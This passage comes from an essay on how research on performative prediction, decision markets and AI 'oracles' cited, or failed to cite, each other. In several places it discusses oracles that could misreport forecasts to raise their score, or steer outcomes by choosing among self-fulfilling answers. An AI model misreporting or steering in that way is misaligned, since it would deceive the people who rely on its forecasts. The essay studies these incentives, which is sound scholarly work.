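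Oesterheld and colleagues make two hedged claims of priority. The first is that, as far as they know, nobody had previously linked performative stability to honesty. Perdomo and colleagues had come close, since they explain in their abstract that stable predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them. Grunberg and Modigliani had looked for much the same thing, a public forecast that would still come true. But both papers were about whether the forecast would be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues added a forecaster who has beliefs and may gain by misreporting them, which makes the question one of honesty. Their claim seems fair if it covers only that addition.

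Second, they say they knew of no earlier work on whether an oracle would have an incentive to give self-consistent answers. Chan had studied similar incentives the year before, but defined an honest forecast as one that reports the probability the event had before the forecast was made. Oesterheld and colleagues cite that paper and accurately describe it as limited to particular reaction functions and yes-or-no events.

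They also looked beyond the three literatures. In the research on scoring rules, they found a 2014 paper by Oka and others whose title mentions a "self-fulfilling prophecy induced by proper scoring rules". The paper concerns people who predict their own actions and can then act to make the prediction come true, so their later actions influence the outcome, not the forecast itself. In philosophy, they cite a 2013 article by Hilary Greaves about cases in which the truth of a claim depends on how strongly someone believes it. Greaves compares theories of what a rational person should believe in such cases, and in some of these cases a person would do best to adopt beliefs she knows to be wrong. Nobody pays this person or reads her forecast, but her problem is very similar to that of an expert who can raise her score by announcing something false.

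The 2023 paper's acknowledgements suggest how the literatures came together. The project came from AI safety. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson did most of their work on it in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, where Evan Hubinger was one of their mentors. Oesterheld knew decision scoring, having published on it with Vincent Conitzer in 2020. For discussions and feedback, the authors also thank Meena Jagadeesan, who knew performative prediction and had co-authored the paper on performative power.

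### Was this the first paper to cite all three?

Work on performative prediction began in 2020, so any earlier paper citing all three literatures would have to date from roughly the three years before May 2023. Two candidates outside the table are Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2020 paper and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and others, 2023). Both share authors with the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, so even if one of them cites all three literatures, the connection would still have come from the same small group.

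The next paper in the table to cite all three also comes from that group. Hudson's 2024 preprint names Othman and Sandholm's paper, published 14 years earlier, as the main work it responds to. Hudson notes that a forecast affects the world mainly through what people do in response, so asking for a separate forecast for each action removes that influence. The conditional forecasts used in decision markets are therefore a possible remedy for the problem with oracles, but they bring back the incentive to misreport that Othman and Sandholm described.

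Hudson claims that competition between forecasters overcomes their impossibility result, and that it is the only solution for a decision maker who wants to use a symmetric scoring rule. The preprint also explains why the older remedies may not suit AI systems. A decision maker might not know the exact probabilities that Chen and colleagues' method requires, and a model that learns from rarely chosen actions needs a lot of training data. Hudson responds to the decision-market literature in detail, while most of the other papers in the table don't mention it.

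The preprint's brief history of the subject is less reliable. Hudson writes that concern about oracles influencing outcomes began with Armstrong and O'Rourke in 2017, and that Perdomo and colleagues then formulated it more rigorously and named it "performative prediction". But Perdomo and colleagues cite no work on oracles, and their examples are loans, traffic, policing, recommendations and share prices. Their reference list suggests that they came to the problem from the study of changing data and strategic behaviour. The two papers describe similar problems, so Hudson had good reason to read them together, but there is no sign that the first led to the second.

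Boeken and colleagues made another connection in 2025 by drawing on Othman and Sandholm and on Oesterheld and Conitzer for a theory of when a performative forecast can be correct. They also cited McCarthy's 1956 article. Of the six lists in the table, only that of Oesterheld and colleagues includes it.

### What the surveys took up

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey introduces newcomers to the related work in economics. It begins with Morgenstern's 1928 thesis and gives a simplified version of the 1954 proofs, which it calls the "GMS theorem" after the three economists' initials. It also cites Merton and the philosopher Roger Buck. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the economists' theories were "lost on the development of statistics and machine learning", which is consistent with the founding paper's reference list.

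They describe three differences between their field and that older work. A machine-learning model may be too simple to predict perfectly, even when its predictions are kept private. People have features as well as outcomes, and a model can change both. And the predictions that cause the change are usually about individuals, whereas the economists were thinking of one public forecast for a whole market or election. The third difference makes the field less like Grunberg and Modigliani's problem, but no less like work on oracles or decision markets, where a forecast may also concern a single decision.

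Their survey cites no paper on decision markets, scoring rules or oracles. It also doesn't cite Chan's paper or the one by Oesterheld and colleagues, although its May 2025 version cites many papers from 2024. The survey and the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues have five references in common, all on performative prediction. Citations between the two fields therefore run in one direction, from the field of Oesterheld and colleagues to the survey's.

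This omission doesn't show that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had never heard of the 2023 paper about honest forecasts. They explain that their survey draws mainly on their own joint work with Jagadeesan, Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, and they don't claim to cover everything. Jagadeesan had also commented on the 2023 paper, so at least one person close to the survey knew of it.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, used a systematic search, so it is easier to tell which works they could have found. In May 2025 they searched two databases for works containing "performative" and a word beginning with "prediction", and searched Google Scholar for "performative prediction" together with "machine learning". They accepted only English-language publications from 2019 to 2025. The searches returned 724 results, 526 after they removed duplicates, and they included 84 works.

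This search could not have found the decision-market papers of 2010 to 2014, because they are too old and predate machine-learning researchers' adoption of the word "performative". Fybish and Susnjak also followed references to and from several important papers, but this added only two works. The search terms match the titles of Chan's paper and the 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. A researcher who started from this kind of search would therefore have to find the 2023 paper and reach decision markets through its references.

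*Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes a more deliberate effort to connect the field with others. Its "Cross-pollination" section covers established research that could be useful for performative prediction. This includes work on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to make a model get it wrong, and algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change a model's decision about them. The paper notes, for example, that training a model on altered inputs, a common defence against adversarial attacks, amounts to repeated gradient descent. The section also draws on Stackelberg games from economics, in which one player moves first and the others respond. These connections mostly concern people who change their own data in response to a model, not forecasters who might misreport.

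The survey nevertheless comes very close to decision markets in its first example, a bank whose high interest rates make default more likely. It says the bank could perhaps solve this problem by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate, which is a conditional forecast like those in Hanson's decision markets. The survey cites nobody for the idea there and turns to applicants who change their finances to suit the model, which it describes as a harder problem.

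## Ideas that did not cross, and why

Researchers who don't cite a result may have worked it out themselves or may have no use for it. To find out what the fields lost by not citing each other, we have to follow particular ideas and ask whether the other fields had their own versions, and what they would have done differently with the originals.

### Honesty about actions not taken

Researchers on decision markets have known since 2010 that an expert can lie without penalty about an action nobody takes. Chen and Kash distinguished honesty about every action from honesty about the actions that might be taken. Early work on performative prediction did not make this distinction. In the two-action example, a forecast that is badly wrong about the better action still counts as stable.

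The field had a weaker version of the idea. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that an operator's data generally don't show how undeployed models would perform. But the deployed model can also make predictions that nobody will check. If a school's model predicts that a student would fail even with extra help, and the school therefore gives her none, no data will ever contradict that prediction.

Michael Kim and Perdomo developed a closer equivalent in 2023, when they studied yes-or-no outcomes that depend on a person's features and on one of a limited number of decisions. As Perdomo explains, they learned a model of what would happen under each decision, which is effectively a conditional forecast. This gave them performatively optimal predictors. Perdomo's 2025 method, which checks forecasts only against the outcomes they produce, gives stable ones. To find the best model, rather than just one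 consistent with her data, an operator also has to learn what would happen under the decisions she doesn't take.

Boeken and colleagues brought the decision-market version into performative prediction in 2025, and it removed one of the field's central problems in some cases. In the two-action example, the misreport was optimal under squared loss because action 1 is easier to predict. If the loss is instead the divergence, which penalizes only inaccuracy, a correct forecast has zero loss, the minimum, so it is both stable and optimal. It is the only forecast with zero loss if each action has some chance of being taken. This result requires that the model can represent the correct forecast and that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The second condition excludes cases such as loan applicants who alter their details to suit the model, which much of the field studies.

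### Weighting scores by the probability of the action

Machine-learning researchers already divided by the probability of an action, but for a different purpose. Suppose a website randomly shows article A to 90% of visitors and article B to the other 10%. To estimate how many clicks it would get if everyone saw B, it can count each click on B ten times. The statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published this kind of weighting for surveys in 1952. By 2000, researchers were using a version of it for *off-policy estimation*, evaluating one way of choosing actions with data collected under another.

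Chen and colleagues used the same division to stop experts from lying, but not everything that statisticians have learned about it carries over. Statisticians often cap large weights, which make estimates erratic, and accept a small bias. Capping an expert's payments can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the decision maker takes the less favoured action one time in a hundred, but multiplies its score by 10 instead of 100. In the two-action example, an honest expert then expects a score of about −0.27, while one who tells the original lie (0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1) expects a higher score, about −0.22.

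Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle didn't need weighting, but some newer designs have the problem that Chen and colleagues solved. In both Heitzig's proposal and the Scientist AI, only the released answer has an outcome to learn from. Heitzig leaves open how to predict what would follow the answers that aren't released. He points to statistical methods that put bounds on quantities the data can't determine, but his review of related work doesn't cover decision markets.

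A decision-market researcher would treat each possible forecast as an action and occasionally publish a different one at random. The newspaper could usually print a 10% risk of a bank run and print 90% one time in a hundred. It would eventually learn what happens after each forecast, but the average risk of a run would rise from 10% to 10.8%, so the experiment would occasionally cause a bank to fail. Wang and Pfeiffer count such deliberately bad choices among the drawbacks of decision markets. The method would suit traffic forecasts better, since a bad forecast only sends some drivers on a slower route.

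Random releases might be enough without weighting. Heitzig notes that his predicting network would be scored on accuracy alone, as long as training never adjusts it for its effect on which answer is selected. Distorting its predictions about rare answers would then not improve its score. Weighting would still help if the network were too simple to predict well after every answer, because training would otherwise favor accuracy after the common ones.

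### A number for influence

Perdomo and colleagues used a single number, the sensitivity ε, to measure how strongly a model shifts its data. This idea did reach the work on oracles. Oesterheld and colleagues adapted it as L_f, which compares probabilities directly instead of using the earth mover's distance, and used L_f to bound how much an oracle misreports.

Regularization, one of the remedies proposed with the original measure, does not carry over to scoring rules. Perdomo and colleagues showed that an operator who wants retraining to settle down can bring stable and optimal models closer together by adding a penalty that makes the loss function curve more sharply. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same penalty would make a scoring rule improper. Experts would then misreport even events they can't influence, which defeats the purpose of paying for honest forecasts. For example,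 suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7. If her payer adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between her forecast and one half, her best report is 0.6.

Decision markets have less use for the measure, because no finite sensitivity describes the max rule. A decision maker who chooses at random could use it, however. Suppose he takes action 0 with probability

0.5 + k × (p₀ − p₁),

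where p₀ and p₁ are the forecasts for the two actions and k measures the expert's influence. If he pays her an unweighted Brier score and k is 0.4, her best report is about 0.48 and 0.28 instead of the true 0.5 and 0.25. If k is 0.2, her errors are about half as large.

An organiser who can't afford weighted payments could use such a calculation to decide how much misreporting to accept. With k at 0.4, his action succeeds only about 40% of the time, because he often takes the worse one. With weighted payments and a 1% chance of taking the less favoured action, he succeeds almost 50% of the time. Giving the expert little influence makes her nearly honest, but it also means he hardly benefits from her advice.

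### The choice among answers that would come true

Researchers who study oracles worry that a system could steer events just by choosing among self-consistent answers. In performative prediction, the original convergence theorem assumes conditions under which only one model is stable, so no such choice arises. When several models are stable, researchers have mostly compared them by their loss. Perdomo, for instance, warns of poor equilibria, where predictions are accurate but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

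The field's nearest equivalent is its work on steering and performative power. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that some of this work treats an optimal model as manipulative, for example when a platform recommends content. In that work, however, the operator steers people by minimizing performative risk, whereas an operator who only retrains her model seems to be following the data.

The worry about oracles also applies to a lender who retrains her model. Suppose that lenders in a district charge higher interest when they expect more defaults, and that higher interest causes more defaults, so that predicted default rates of 10% and 30% would each prove correct. A lender who starts with a pessimistic model may end up at 30% through honest retraining. She can show an auditor that her model fits the data as well as any model could. An auditor who had read the work on oracles would also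 ask which model she started with, and whether a different one would have led to 10%.

Economists have long studied situations with several equilibria. Heitzig notes that the theorem behind his set-valued answers also gives the highest and lowest equilibria in a class of games that Milgrom and Roberts analysed in 1990. In these games, each player has a stronger incentive to do more of something when the others do more of it, much as one depositor's withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw.

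Researchers in performative prediction have begun to notice the work on honest oracles. Perdomo's 2025 paper cites Oesterheld and colleagues, but lists their paper among work on finding stable models. Their paper also gives an account of why a forecaster would prefer one stable forecast to another, which other researchers in his field seem less likely to discover for themselves.

### The existence result of 1954

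Proofs from 1954 show that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Neither the founding paper on performative prediction nor the work of Oesterheld and colleagues cites them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later recovered the proofs, and describe the convergence theorem for retraining as an algorithmic counterpart to them.

Recovering the result from the 1954 papers helped Perdomo say exactly what he had added. In his terms, it guarantees only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, so he could present his multicalibrated forecasts as a stronger answer to the economists' question.

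The references also lead to later economics. Heitzig identifies the same fixed point in John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Economists also had an early version of the convergence condition. Mordecai Ezekiel's *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938) analysed markets in which farmers expect last year's price to continue. Price swings in these markets die out if supply responds less strongly to price than demand does. In the wheat example, this is the same condition as ε < 1, under which retraining a single forecast converges.

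### Why the ideas stayed apart

Different aims explain some of the gaps. Regularization did not carry over because operators want low loss and payers want honesty. For the same reason, researchers in one field can call a forecast optimal when those in another would call it dishonest. But different aims don't explain why people overlooked the 1954 papers. Grunberg and Modigliani wanted a public forecast that would still be right after people had heard it, which is almost exactly what Oesterheld and colleagues mean by an honest forecast.

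The fields also make different assumptions about who knows how people will react. The organiser of a decision market knows how forecasts lead to actions, but a newspaper doesn't know how its readers will respond. Weighting requires the payer to know the probability of each action, so this difference limits where it can be used. But the difference doesn't explain well why performative prediction neglects untaken actions, because a school that gives extra help to students below a cutoff knows its own rule just as well as the organiser of a decision market does.

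Vocabulary seems to have mattered more. A forecast that is still right after its announcement is a "correct public prediction" in the economists' work, a "fixed point" in the work on oracles and a "performatively stable" model in machine learning. Chen and colleagues called their weighted payment a "decision scoring rule", so a machine-learning researcher who searched for inverse-probability weighting could easily have missed it. Even shared terms can mislead, as Boeken and colleagues warn about "incentive compatible". Chen and colleagues used it to mean that honest reporting is strictly best for the forecaster, while Boeken and colleagues mean that the reports that are best for the forecaster are also best for the decision maker.

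Much of the work on oracles appeared in online forums, which may help explain why machine-learning researchers didn't cite it. Research on decision markets didn't have this disadvantage, since Chen and Kash presented their paper at an established international conference on autonomous agents in 2011. Oracle researchers had no difficulty finding formal publications, yet Armstrong and O'Rorke cited nothing on decision markets.

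The researchers were not always far apart, either. Chen and the three colleagues who co-wrote the 2011 paper all worked at Harvard, whose research group on economics and computer science still hosts it. Ian Kash, one of those colleagues, belonged to Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society. Perdomo was also at Harvard in 2025, and the same centre supported his work. The review of related research in his 2025 paper covers economics, sociology, philosophy and machine learning but mentions no paper on decision markets. The two papers are fourteen years apart, and people may have talked without citing each other, but distance is not a convincing explanation for the missing citation.

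Oesterheld and his co-authors had already proved early versions of their results when another researcher told them about performative prediction. They then found that most of these results had counterparts in that literature. Different vocabulary kept people from finding the related work by searching, so someone who already knew both fields had to point out the connection.

### Did the gaps do any harm?

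The missing citations arguably did very little harm. Othman and Sandholm's theorem concerns a decision that switches abruptly when two forecasts tie, and the convergence theorem for retraining excludes such switches. Weighted payments require a known probability for each action, which a newspaper's readers don't supply. Anyone who borrowed one of these results would have had to prove it again under new assumptions, and might have found it quicker to start afresh. Separate work also has advantages. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their special case and different perspective led to results unique to their setting, such as the limit on how far an oracle's forecast can be from the truth.

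Chan's 2022 paper, which doesn't mention Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, supports this view. Citing the rule would have given Chan a comparison but wouldn't have solved the problem. In Chan's drift model, if an event's 70% probability moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, an expert paid by the symmetric quadratic rule and never audited does best by announcing 76.7%. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, she would announce 93.3%. Their rule rewards her for making the event happen, which is useful when she is recommending an action but harmful when she can make the event more likely by exaggerating.

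Duplicated work is also normal in science. Robert Merton, who had written about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that most discoveries are in principle *multiples*, meaning that several people make them independently or would have done so. The limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the self-consistent one is a good example, since Oesterheld and his co-authors worked on it before they knew that Perdomo and colleagues had proved something similar. The two papers of 1954 are a weaker example, because Modigliani and Simon were colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Multiples waste some effort, but each field still gets the result.

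A more serious loss occurs when two fields each have part of a result and nobody puts the parts together. The information scientist Don Swanson called this *undiscovered public knowledge* in 1986. He had noticed some medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Together the papers suggested fish oil as a treatment, but the two groups of researchers didn't cite each other and nobody had proposed it.

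The neglect of untaken actions fits Swanson's description and is evidence that the gaps did some harm. By 2011, researchers on decision markets had conditional forecasts and knew that every action needs some chance of being taken. By 2020, machine-learning researchers had defined stable and optimal models and shown that the two can conflict. A reader of both literatures could have seen that conditional forecasts and occasional random decisions would lead retraining to the right answer in problems like the two-action example. Boeken and colleagues published a general version of this result in 2025. They also introduced the use of divergence as a score, so the delay was not entirely due to researchers not reading each other's work.

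Five years is a short delay, and there is no evidence that it led any bank or hospital to make worse decisions. The same combination could still be useful elsewhere. Heitzig's question about answers that are never released was still open in 2026, fifteen years after Chen and colleagues showed how to get honest forecasts about actions that are almost never taken.
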